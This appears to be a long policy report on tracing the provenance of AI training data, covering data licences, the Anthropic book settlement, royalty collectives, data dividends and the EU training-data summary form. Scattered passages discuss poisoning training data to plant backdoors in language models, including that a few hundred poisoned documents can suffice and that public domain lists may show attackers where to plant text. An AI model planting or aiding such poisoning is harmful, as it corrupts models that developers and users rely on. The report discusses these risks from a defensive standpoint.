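The law firm Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends warranties of data integrity, deadlines for reporting incidents, and rights to audit or request documents. Its advice is for organisations that buy AI systems, but a developer could put the same terms in a data licence. An integrity warranty is hard to enforce when poisoned data plants a backdoor, because the developer may never discover it. Prompt notice of an incident could help more. If a forum that licenses its posts learns that an attacker planted some last month and tells the developer, the developer may be able to remove them before training.

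An audit right helps establish provenance only if it lets the buyer inspect the supplier's records. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency can inspect how its workplace customers use published material, but a developer that wants to know whether a plumber who posted on a forum agreed to the sale of those posts needs to inspect the forum's records. Neither arrangement gives the plumber any right of inspection.

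Audits can also be superficial. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK at companies that use AI in their core business. The interviewees described compliance checks that focused more on whether documents existed than on their quality. They also said that some external auditors and the companies they audited discussed problems before the auditors wrote the official report. These accounts concern compliance in general, including security certificates, but a data audit could go wrong in the same way.

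When a forum licenses its users' posts, a limit on resale can reduce the number of parties that handle the posts before they reach a developer. But it doesn't record who those parties are, and the forum would need some way to find out that a buyer had broken the limit. If a confidentiality clause prevents the developer from naming the forum, researchers can't ask the forum's users whether they agreed. EU rules that require some disclosure of licensed data can limit this secrecy, but the parties to a private contract have no reason to remove it.

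### What Reddit sells

Reddit's licences show that a well-paid seller may know little about who wrote the data it sells. By early 2024, the company had signed data licences worth $203 million. According to 404 Media's *Reddit*, it told investors that these contracts would pay at least that much over the next two to three years. Jia and colleagues mistakenly write that Reddit had already banked the money.

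Reddit reported non-advertising revenue of $15.2 million in 2023, $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025 in *Revenue* (2026), a note to its annual accounts. PPC Land describes this income as mainly data licensing. Reddit therefore probably didn't earn the full $203 million until 2025. At the end of that year, it expected another $143.7 million from long-term contracts, most of them for content.

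Reddit's archive contained more than one billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft prospectus. In the same document, the company offered customers access to "anonymous, public discussion" and explained that users don't have to reveal their identities. Its terms of use allow it to license their posts, so it can sell a comment without knowing who wrote it. If Reddit never asked for the writer's name, Google can't get it from Reddit by paying for the data.

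If Reddit delivers usernames with the text, a developer could still use them to remove everything from an account that had planted poisoned posts.

Paying Reddit doesn't stop outsiders from adding to the archive, since anyone can open an account and post. Reddit told investors that volunteer moderators or voting users have reviewed any content that gains traction on the site. That should catch a lot of visible spam. But a document doesn't need to be popular to poison a model, and in some experiments 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. A developer could discard comments with few votes, but would lose many honest ones too.

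A newspaper usually has better records of who wrote its text than a forum does, because it paid its journalists and often printed their names. Editors also read most of the text before publication, which makes it harder for a stranger to plant malicious content. But a newspaper's archive may also contain agency reports, freelance articles and readers' comments, and the right to publish these doesn't necessarily include the right to license them for AI training.

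### Stock images, scraped pages and missing consent

Adobe pays contributors to its stock library, which it used to train its image generator, Firefly. The library included AI-generated images. Adobe's records could show who uploaded such an image and gave permission for its use, but that contributor might have made it with another company's model. Tracing the image further back would then require finding out what data that model was trained on, and perhaps neither Adobe nor the contributor knows.

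If the contributor honestly labelled the image as AI-generated, they weren't fabricating data, and Adobe could have left the image out of Firefly's training. A photographer who passed off an AI image as a photograph would be fabricating data, but the payment would look the same.

Having a person check each image can cost more than licensing it. Freepik, another image library, licensed about 200 million images for 2 to 4 cents each, or about $6 million per licence, according to magis in *AI Data Licensing Deals*. At 3 cents an image, about seven seconds of work by a checker earning $15 an hour costs as much as the image. At that wage, spending one minute on every image would cost $50 million. The buyer of such a library has to rely on automatic checks, a small sample or the seller's warranty.

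Data brokers add another gap in provenance. Pachal reports that companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily copy web pages on a large scale and sell the results to AI developers, advertising agencies, investment firms and even other publishers. One estimate put the market at about $1 billion. The broker's invoice shows who sold the copy, but the publisher may never have agreed to the sale or received any of the money. Most of this material is used to generate answers rather than to train models, but a training corpus bought this way would have the same problem.

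A good broker could record the address of each page and the time it was copied, which would help a developer trace a suspicious passage to its source. These records wouldn't give the developer permission to use the text. They also wouldn't protect the corpus from someone who had altered a page before the broker copied it, so the purchased data would have much the same weaknesses as data from an unpaid crawl.

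Some sellers may also lie about consent. Four of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed raised this concern, and all four worked in IT infrastructure or security. They described vendors who obtained data from someone else and claimed to be its original source. They also pointed out that a buyer cannot tell whether a vendor has mixed records collected with and without consent.

Suppose a broker holds 700 forum posts whose authors agreed to a sale and 300 whose authors didn't. It deletes the usernames, combines the files and warrants that it has consent for all 1,000. The buyer can't tell which posts lack consent by reading them. It would need a consent record for each post and a way to confirm that the person who consented was the author.

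Eleven of the 15 professionals thought their industry relied too much on good faith. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, and the paper names no vendors, so the interviews can't show how often sellers lie. But they suggest that some people who work with purchased data consider a vendor's word weak evidence.

### How the Anthropic settlement identified its books

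Anthropic reached a $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors and publishers over a large collection of books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. To divide the money, the parties had to agree on which books the settlement covered and find the copyright owners.

The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out which books the settlement covers. A book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers used by the book trade and Amazon. Its owner also had to have registered the US copyright within five years of first publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

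These rules made it possible to match pirated files to public records. Information in the files and in commercial book catalogues linked each book to an ISBN or ASIN, which led to a copyright registration. The final list identified each work by its registration number to avoid counting it twice. The number of works fell sharply at the first step.

| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| In the pirate libraries | about 7 million |
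| On the settlement's list | 482,460 |
| Notice apparently reached a possible owner | 480,114 |
| Someone claimed a payment | 449,731 |

Only about 7% of the pirated works made the list. Most of the others were foreign books or had no US registration, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The list therefore gives details mainly for works that were already in a public registry. Several Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to widen the eligibility rules.

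The settlement administrator looked for owners through authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office, the company that issues American ISBNs, Amazon and web searches. It sent notices to 594,945 possible owners. The court put the administrator's expenses at about $15 million, or $31 for each work on the list. That is affordable when each book brings in thousands of dollars, but it's about a thousand times what Freepik charged for a picture, and it would be unaffordable for identifying the author of each Reddit comment.

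#### Who could check the list

Authors could look for their books on the list and object to mistakes. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May 2026, one author complained that the list treated each registration number as a single work even when the registration covered several books. Another author had found several claim numbers attached to the same title. The court replied that the claim numbers were only administrative and that the copyright registration identified the work.

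The court refused to add missing books to the list. Their owners get no payment but keep the right to sue, because the settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over listed works. Anthropic therefore also has a reason to want a complete list, since every omission leaves it open to another lawsuit.

An author whose book was missing couldn't search Anthropic's files for it. The authors' lawyers had better access through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, and the court described both sides as reasonably well informed about the facts. A publisher that signs an ordinary licence has no comparable power to demand evidence from a developer.

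In *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, explain that Anthropic must destroy the books it downloaded from the two libraries, along with any copies made from them. Destroying them protects the owners from further use of the pirated copies, but will make it harder to check the list against the original downloads.

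#### Who receives the money

A book on the list can have an author, a co-author and a publisher who each hold a different share of the rights. For most books other than educational ones, claimants could accept a standard split. Otherwise, the shares depended on their contracts. The administrator planned to send every claimant a form by 4 September 2026 showing the proposed shares for each work, with 30 days to object.

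If claimants disagree, the administrator first tries to help them settle. A court-appointed special master decides any remaining disputes, and nobody can appeal. Authors and publishers have a reason to check each other's claims because a larger share for one leaves less for the other. Educational books have needed particular attention. *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*, from the textbook authors' association TAA, describes two members sharing the arguments they had made for their percentages to help others prepare their own.

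This process produces better evidence of ownership than a seller's warranty, because a rival claimant can submit a publishing contract that contradicts a false claim. It offers less protection if an impostor is the only claimant. Outsiders can't review the evidence in disputed cases, because contracts and other papers sent to the special master remain sealed.

By mid-April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, compared with roughly 10% in a typical class action, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The final figure was 93.2%. The prospect of payment gave owners a reason to supply information that Anthropic had not collected when it took the books.

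The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. In their *Status Report* (2026), filed on 2 September, the law firms Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser expected to distribute about $2,203.56 per claimed work by 15 November, where the claimants agreed and had provided their payment details. Anthropic must pay the last $450 million, plus interest, by 25 September 2027, or sooner if it completes a qualifying funding round. Lawyers left out of the fee award filed two appeals, which concern only the fees and don't prevent payments to authors.

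#### What Anthropic bought

The settlement releases Anthropic from claims over its past copying of the listed books, but it does not license any future use of them. Authors also keep any claims over what Anthropic's models produce. Some objectors had asked for a licensing scheme, credit for sources in the models' answers or the deletion of models. The court ruled that these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

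A book's presence on the list also does not show that it helped to train a model people can use. Writer Beware describes the pirate libraries as datasets that Anthropic used for training. In the settlement, however, Anthropic represents that no part of either dataset was in the training corpus of any large language model it has released commercially. The court quoted the company's representation but did not describe an independent test of it. An author can use the list to confirm that Anthropic downloaded a particular book, but has to rely on the company's account of what it did with the book afterwards.

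## Royalty pools, data dividends and collective bargaining

The Anthropic settlement divided its money once, according to a fixed list of books, but a royalty pool divides money every month or quarter, so someone has to keep counting whose work the buyer has used. A developer that crawls the web for free doesn't need this count. However, the count covers only the kind of use that the pool pays for, and every member has a reason to inflate its share.

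### From fee to payout

Suppose an AI search engine earns $10 million a year and agrees to pay a collective 10% of it. With these and other invented figures, the money moves in four steps:

1. The search engine pays the collective $1 million.
2. The collective keeps 10% for its own costs, which leaves $900,000 for its members.
3. The search engine sends a usage report listing the pages it used. The collective converts the report into points, say one for a page that the engine only read and four for a page that it quoted and credited.
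4. The collective adds up the points and divides the $900,000 in proportion.

If the total is one million points, each is worth 90 cents, and a home-repair forum with 20,000 points receives $18,000. The plumber who wrote one of its popular answers gets some of that only if the forum has agreed to share it.

Now suppose another member runs software that keeps asking the search engine questions that only that member's pages answer, and gains 250,000 extra points. The total rises to 1.25 million, so each point is worth only 72 cents. The cheat collects $180,000 from the fake questions, the forum's payment falls to $14,400, and the search engine still pays $1 million. Fraud in a pool therefore takes money from the other members but not from the buyer, although the buyer's records are the best place to look for it.

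If the search engine paid a fixed price for each use instead of sharing out a pool, every fake use would cost it money. It would then have a strong reason to catch cheats, but also a reason to leave out genuine uses.

### The Internet Licensing Collective and Yahoo

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), the non-profit that licenses publishers' content to Yahoo, began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective. It took its new name in November 2026, when it announced the Yahoo deal. According to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms back the collective.

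Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' pages in Scout, its AI search engine. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the ILC, would not tell Guaglione the amount but said it depends on revenue. Under the ILC's rules, what a publisher earns depends on how much of its content Scout retrieves, displays or uses to support an answer (called grounding), and on whether Scout credits the publisher. In Guaglione's example, a page that an AI product uses to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that the product displays and credits to the Associated Press.

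Only Yahoo can see directly what Scout does with a page, so the count has to start from Yahoo's records. A publisher's own server logs can show visits by Yahoo's crawler, but not how many answers Scout draws from a saved copy, which could be a thousand or none.

The collective itself may be able to check more. RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet*, a web page that predates the change of name, offers to track usage and audit licence compliance for members. A companion page for buyers, *Collective Licensing for AI Companies*, offers tools for sending usage reports. These are the collective's promises, and only a clause in the licence could oblige Yahoo to open its records. Digiday reported that a committee of publishers was drafting a standard licence and planned to make it public, which would at least let outsiders read any audit clause.

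Leeds described the ILC as having "clear, incentive-aligned allocation rules". Clear rules would let a publisher recalculate its payment from the usage report, but not check whether the report was complete.

Yahoo is also an unusual first customer because it publishes a great deal itself. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*, by Veseling, listed it in April 2026 among the companies the collective already represented. Yahoo may therefore receive money from collective licences as well as pay for them, so its agreement is weak evidence that an AI developer with no publishing business would accept the same terms.

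A publisher can join one month, leave the next and sign its own deals in the meantime, according to Veseling. The Reuters Institute reports that publishers would also be able to add or withdraw specific content in real time. A search engine can stop fetching a withdrawn page, but a developer that has already trained on it can't easily undo that. The developer would therefore need a dated record to prove that it had a licence when it copied the page.

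The collective's system is supposed to create such a record. In January 2026 the collective sent a House of Lords committee *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, which describes its way of attaching machine-readable licence terms to web pages. In a comparison with other standards, the document lists RSL as "yes" for an audit trail of permissions but "no" for authenticity, meaning the ability to confirm that content is genuine, trace its origin or detect changes. If an attacker poisoned the text on a member's page, the developer could prove it had the right to copy the page but couldn't use RSL to detect the change.

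### Google's pay-per-value programme

Google is testing a different arrangement, the AI contribution pilot. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google pays a website when it judges that the site's content contributed significantly to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google had approached at least dozens of publishers by September 2026, and the programme appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones.

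Google does the counting, and participants see a monthly sum on a page of Search Console, the service website owners use to monitor their search traffic. The page shows some past payments but doesn't explain how Google calculated them. A person quoted by Davies and Guaglione called the system "quite black box". If a forum's payment falls from $300 to $100, its owner can't tell whether Google used fewer of its pages, raised the standard for a significant contribution or made a mistake. The owner can leave the programme but has no apparent way to check the figure.

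Google both measures the contribution and pays for it, so it has an incentive to keep the count low. A buyer paying into a pool with a fixed total doesn't have that incentive. But Google also loses money if it pays for spam, and its secrecy makes the system harder to cheat because spammers don't know what counts as a significant contribution. Google could let an independent auditor test the calculation in confidence, which would give publishers some assurance without revealing the formula to spammers.

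ProRata, which makes an AI search tool for publishers' own websites, also calculates each publisher's share itself. It promises publishers half of the revenue from advertisements in its answers and divides the money by estimating how much of each answer came from each publisher, according to the Reuters Institute. Its agreements cover almost 1,500 publications. A publisher that disputes its share would need to know how ProRata makes the estimate.

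### Why a count of answers doesn't describe a training corpus

Yahoo's licence and Google's pilot pay mainly for using content in AI answers. Google has said explicitly that it does not intend to pay for training on the open web. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) covers a policy paper in which Google defended training on public pages and described its pilot payments for answers. Digiday reported that Google's head of public policy for copyright told the UK parliament the company didn't need a licence to train on content outside a paywall.

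Google buys some material that isn't public. It says it pays for specialised creative and educational content to improve "a variety of products and services", which may or may not include training. A payment for one use can also come with permission for another. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, citing The Information, reports that Google asked publishers for broad rights over their content in a separate pilot that puts AI summaries of articles in Google News and Gemini.

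A publisher therefore can't infer from its royalties what a model learned from. A radiator guide that the developer copied into a training corpus years ago might earn nothing because nobody asks about radiators. A news report published this morning might earn a lot even though no model has trained on it.

A pool for training would need another measure of use. A developer could report how many words it took from each member, but this would reward long documents and filler. It could try to estimate how much each member's data improved the model, but this would have the same measurement problems as Shapley payments and would also let members gain from duplicate identities. Mather Economics has estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, according to Guaglione. That is a forecast from an economic model, but even 15% would be enough money to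 attract cheats.

### Fake listeners in music streaming

Music services have for years divided royalty pools according to how often listeners play each recording, and some people fake plays to collect more.

In September 2024, US federal prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, over an alleged scheme that collected more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and used automated accounts to play them billions of times. The indictment cites a 2017 email estimating that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent a play, that would bring in about $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

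The AI-generated songs made the fake plays less conspicuous. A service would notice if an unknown song suddenly had 661,440 plays a day, but the same number spread over 100,000 songs is fewer than seven plays a day for each song.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects some of the streaming royalties owed to songwriters in the US, stopped paying Smith in 2023 and asked about possible fraud. A pool that holds money for a while before paying it out can refuse to pay a cheat, so the held money works much like the deposit in the theoretical model. The pool also has records of a member's plays across many services, while each service has only its own.

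The French streaming service Deezer reported in January 2026 that it was receiving more than 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 39% of new deliveries. It classed up to 85% of plays of such tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its catalogue. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent. These figures depend on its own detection methods, which it also markets, and they don't include fraudulent plays that those methods miss.

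A pool that pays for AI answers can be cheated in much the same way as a streaming pool. Software can ask questions as easily as it can play songs, and AI can write thousands of pages for the answers to draw on. The ILC's extra credit for pages that an answer displays might reduce cheating if Scout shows only reliable sources, but it also gives cheats a reason to focus on getting their pages displayed.

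A training-data market has no listeners for bots to imitate. The developer chooses what goes into its corpus, and running a bot on the finished product doesn't change how many documents the developer has already copied. Fraudsters are more likely to upload worthless documents, which can harm a model directly, whereas fake plays leave the songs unchanged. Both problems can occur together if a developer licenses a whole music catalogue, because it may include tracks made only to collect royalties from fake plays.

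### False locations on the Helium network

Some networks pay for data in cryptocurrency tokens and rely on software to check it. Helium, a wireless network, rewards people for running small radio devices called hotspots. In its original system, a hotspot sent out a signal and nearby hotspots reported receiving it. These reports were evidence that the network covered the area.

Helium hotspots earned less when they were close together, because a second device in the same street added little coverage, and this gave owners a reason to lie about location. Some kept several devices in one place, registered them at addresses far apart and had them confirm one another's signals. In response, Helium published a list of suspect hotspots and excluded them from these rewards.

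This resembles paid data work more closely than fake listening does, because the cheats were selling false reports they had produced themselves. It also shows how a sensible rule against duplicate data can create a new reason to fabricate. A developer that paid extra for plumbing advice from underrepresented regions would give workers a similar reason to falsely claim they lived there.

Radio signals weaken with distance, so Helium could check reports by using software to compare a signal's reported strength with the distance between the registered addresses. A text buyer has no comparable physical law for checking whether a plumber in Kenya wrote an answer from experience or copied it from a chatbot. The Helium reports also determined who got paid for coverage, not what an AI model learned, so the case doesn't show how much damage fabricated training data would do.

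### Equal and scaled dividends

A data dividend raises the same problem of how to divide the money, but among millions of people instead of a few thousand publishers. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues set out the main disagreement, which is whether to treat data as capital or as labor. They argue that companies treat it as capital that they gather from users and then own, which gives users too little reason to contribute useful data. They associate this view with proposals for a basic income to support people whose jobs are automated. They propose instead to treat contributing data as work and pay people for it, with data unions bargaining on their behalf.

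Paying people for work requires evidence that they did it. The records a data dividend needs, and the ways people can cheat it, depend on how it divides the money.

| How the money is divided | What a cheat could fake | What records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all residents | Extra residents, but no data | A list of residents |
| Equally among registered contributors | Extra accounts and just enough data to qualify | A list of contributors and proof that each contributed |
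| By amount of data | Filler, copies and machine-made text | A count of each person's data |
| By contribution to a model | Data designed to score well, and extra accounts | A link from each item to a person, and a way to measure its effect |

*Schneier on Security*'s proposal to pay every American falls into the first row. Nobody could earn more under it by writing rubbish. But the government could run the scheme from a list of residents without knowing whose words were in any corpus, so it would not help establish provenance.

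A data dividend might not trace each person's data because the sums involved are small. The payments in Gyeonggi totaled about $36,000. A hypothetical $1 billion fund for 250 million people would pay $4 each. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement spent about $31 per listed work. If tracing one person's data cost a quarter of that, tracing everyone's would cost nearly twice the value of the fund.

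Paying people according to how much they contribute could justify keeping better records about those who receive the most, but they may be a small group. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), Vincent, Li and colleagues simulated dividends with well-known datasets and algorithms. They found that seemingly harmless design choices could concentrate the money among a few people and create gaps between demographic groups. Such a scheme might keep detailed records about some contributors and almost none about the rest, and the holders of the best-paid accounts might have the most to gain from fraud.

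A developer that owes a royalty on each article saves money by leaving some out of its report. An equal dividend funded by a fixed share of the developer's revenue removes that incentive, because disclosing another million articles doesn't increase the payment. The developer may still fear lawsuits or want to hide its methods from competitors.

None of these designs deters a poisoner who wants to change the model for reasons other than payment, and paying everyone equally doesn't help the developer decide whose documents to trust.

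Current European proposals lean towards collective payment for training. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published in November 2026, proposes a mechanism based on EU copyright and market-access law, and follows a call by the French AI company Mistral for a European levy. Open Future argues that licences reach mainly the largest rightsholders and developers, and can't cover most of the content in training corpora. This is a good argument for spreading the money more widely, but much of the money would then be for works with no contract or invoice, so the scheme would need to decide how much evidence of authorship to require.

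Even reliably linking a work to its rightsholder may not identify the person who made it. Rijo (2026) reports that a University of Amsterdam paper on AI levies raises this problem (*AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*).

### What a collective can trace

A collective that negotiates for many rightsholders could keep a registry of their works. This would be especially useful for web articles, which have no equivalent of the ISBN. One news agency report can appear at 50 addresses under 50 headlines. If the collective gave every copy the same identifier, a developer could tell that the 50 pages were one licensed report, and could remove them all if the agency discovered a mistake or an attack. The music industry already gives recordings standard codes for a similar purpose.

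Members of a collective can also share the cost of an audit. If inspecting a developer's records costs $200,000, a forum that receives $18,000 a year would never pay for it alone, but 3,000 members could pay about $67 each. The collective could also use one team of inspectors bound to secrecy, which a developer might accept more readily than visits from thousands of publishers.

Denmark has the closest thing to a test of collective bargaining in news publishing. The Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) represents almost all of the country's news industry, including its public broadcaster, according to the Reuters Institute. A developer that wants to license Danish news can deal with one body instead of tracing the owner of every article. DPCMO also helps its members use outside services that monitor AI companies' access to their websites.

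So far, this bargaining has produced little evidence of what data the companies used. DPCMO has interim agreements with search engines covering the snippets they display, but none with most of the large generative AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that neither OpenAI nor Google, the maker of Gemini, disputed having trained on Danish content, but both refused to pay. In February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that the company trained on DPCMO members' work until at least the summer of 2024. A lawsuit might force OpenAI to reveal which articles it used, as evidence in the Anthropic case revealed which books that company had used, but few publishers could afford to sue alone.

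The law may limit what collectives can do. Crowell's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* warns that collective licensing carries antitrust risks, because competitors negotiate a price together, and that the terms may be hard to enforce.

### Blanket licences and data strikes

A blanket licence is attractive because it lets the buyer use everything a collective represents for one price. The collective can therefore get paid without building a registry. The buyer has to list what it used only if someone asks for the list to divide the money, and even then a survey or an estimate may be enough.

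Collecting societies have managed without such lists before. Under its distribution rules, ALCS (2026), the UK society that collects fees for writers, divides some overseas income from accessible copies of works according to survey data or other information from the foreign society. If that society supplies none, the ALCS board decides on a "clear and equitable basis" for dividing the money. This is reasonable for small sums, but a writer couldn't use such a payment to prove that anyone had copied their book.

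An extended collective licence further weakens the link between having permission to use a work and knowing its origin. It lets a collective license the works of everyone in a sector, including non-members, except those who opt out, as News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains. A developer could then have a complete legal record of its permission to use a photograph even though neither it nor the collective knew who took it.

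Bargaining also depends on the power to refuse. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated users withholding data from recommender systems and concluded that such strikes could be effective. *Data Leverage* (2021), by Vincent and different colleagues, distinguishes withholding data from giving it to a competitor and from deliberately supplying harmful data. Withholding data creates no bad data and can leave a useful record, such as a dated list of works that a collective's members have withdrawn. Supplying harmful data works only if the developer doesn't know which items to remove.

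Selling contributors' work can provoke them to tamper with it. In May 2024, after the programming forum Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, some users who objected to the forum selling their work deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. The site restored the answers from earlier versions and suspended accounts. These users acted openly, but a user who slipped a plausible error into a rarely read answer would have been much harder to catch.

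A collective can discourage this by expelling members who corrupt their own data and withholding their unpaid royalties, if it can identify them. The threat will deter members less if they can leave after a month or expect little money. It won't deter the plumber on a forum if only the forum is a member.

### India's proposed mandatory licence

In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any lawfully accessed copyrighted work, and rightsholders could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties based on revenue once they sold a product. This is a form of statutory licence. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, calls such licences "generally disfavored" because the government sets the terms. The paper opened a consultation and did not change the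 law. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, objected to the mandatory payments.

A new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and pass it to societies representing different kinds of work. Rightsholders outside these societies could still be paid if they registered their works. The proposal would give many more creators a reason to record what they own, including those too small to interest a developer in a separate deal.

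Registration shows who claims to own a work, not whether a developer trained on it. Because the fee would depend on revenue, the developer could calculate it without a list of works. The societies would need some other way to divide the money, and a crude method would encourage people to register fabricated works. Suppose a society had $1 million to divide equally among 100,000 registered books, or $10 for each. Someone who registered another 10,000 AI-written booklets would collect about $91,000 and reduce everyone else's payment to $9.09 a book. The society could stop this particular scheme by refusing to pay for works published after the developer had assembled its corpus, provided the registry recorded reliable dates.

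Enforcing the condition that developers access works lawfully requires more detailed records than collecting the royalty does. A developer could pay the full royalty and still break the rules by taking a novel from a pirate library. To detect that, an inspector would need to know where the developer got its copy, which neither the novelist's registration nor the royalty payment would show.

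## Public disclosures of training data and outside reviews of them

Few people can inspect a developer's records, so most depend on what it publishes. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The rule covers free and open models as well as commercial ones. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the rule took effect.

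The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover pages that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them. A paid licence like Yahoo's, for use in search answers, would therefore not appear in it.

### What the EU form requires for each source

The disclosure rule is most demanding for scraped data. The developer must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and describe the kinds of site it copied. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A developer that scraped ten million domains would have to list a million, which would probably include a large home-repair forum but not a plumber's site with 40 articles. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a start-up that ran the same crawl would list only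 1,000.

The ranking method is unclear, and Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers might rank domains separately for each type of media or all together. For example, a crawler might take 2 gigabytes of text from a forum and 500 gigabytes of pictures from a photo site. In a single ranking by file size, text forums could drop off the list because photo sites rank above them. Bertuzzi warned that such vague wording could encourage developers to disclose less.

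The developer must name and link to a dataset that anyone can download for free only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The 196,640 pirated books in Books3 would hold about 26 billion tokens if a book averages 130,000. The developer could therefore describe a collection like Books3 in general terms without naming it.

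The form requires less detail about paid data. A developer that has licences from rightsholders or their representatives ticks "yes" and marks the types of media, but doesn't have to name the sellers or say how much it bought. If it got private data from anyone else, such as a broker, it must name the main datasets only if they are publicly known, and otherwise describe their contents in general terms. It reports labelling that it commissioned from people under "other sources", with a narrative description. The form has no field for who did the labelling or how the developer checked it.

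The table shows what a developer would have to disclose about the retired plumber's forum answer, depending on how it got the text.

| How the developer got the answer | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|
| Its own crawler copied the forum | The forum's domain name, if it is in the top 10% |
| It downloaded a public dataset that includes the forum | The dataset's name and a link, if it is large |
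| The forum licensed its archive on its users' behalf | "Yes" and "text" |
| A broker with the right to license for the users sold it | "Yes" and "text" |
| A broker without that right sold it | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| A labelling company paid the plumber to write it | A narrative description of the source |

Developers report the total amount of training text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They don't have to break the total down by source, so the reported figure could be the same whether 1% or 60% of the text was licensed.

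### Why the Commission asks less about licensed data

The Commission wanted to protect developers' trade secrets. It explains in the notice that limited disclosure is enough for licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the licences.

This argument is reasonable when applied to a newspaper that owns its journalists' articles. The newspaper has the contract and knows what it sold, even if a confidentiality clause stops it from telling anyone. But it may not know which models the developer trained on the articles.

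The argument doesn't hold for the plumber. The Commission's category of licensed data includes deals with collecting societies and with "legitimate content aggregators" that may license works on behalf of rightsholders. If the forum is such an aggregator, the plumber owns the copyright in the answer but isn't a party to the licence, and learns of the sale only if the forum or the press reveals it.

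The developer also has to decide which category a deal belongs in. Google's purchase of Reddit's archive is public knowledge. A developer in Google's position only has to tick "yes" if Reddit counts as its users' representative, but has to name the dataset if it doesn't. The notice doesn't specify how much authority a website's terms of use must give it over users' content to count as their representative.

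Besides informing rightsholders, the Commission wants the summaries to help researchers study the limits of a model and to help people find out how developers use their personal data. Neither of these groups is party to a licence. The notice also recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain missing from the published list. This voluntary disclosure doesn't cover archives that developers bought.

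A developer that licenses a site instead of scraping it therefore has less to disclose. Licences cost too much for anyone to buy them just to shorten a list, but the public still loses information when a developer licenses a site for other reasons. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that the large developers all train on essentially the same public material, and that their complete domain lists would be nearly identical. If so, much of the difference between their corpora comes from data they buy or produce themselves, and the form reveals least about the data they buy.

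None of the required fields concerns poisoning. A list of domains could help researchers check whether a developer had copied a site known for propaganda, but it could also show an attacker which sites to target. The added risk is probably small for the biggest sites, since attackers can already look up what Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has copied.

### What developers have filed

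Many developers ignored the rule at first. In December 2025, Open Future found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short descriptions of the training data for their new models. OpenAI's was one sentence that mentioned public information, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

OpenAI now uses the Commission's form, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is still short on detail. On licensing, OpenAI added a third option, "Other", instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display content, access to archives that aren't public, or both. OpenAI has a well-known contract with News Corp, but readers can't tell from this answer whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on News Corp's articles.

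OpenAI said it had also obtained private data from other third parties. It did not name the datasets and described them only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

The summary describes paid human work in two sentences. According to the summary, OpenAI and its vendors create data for many kinds of task, and experienced professionals helped produce examples of real-world office work. It doesn't name the vendors, explain how they looked for AI-written answers, or state whether they checked that professionals had the right to supply their work.

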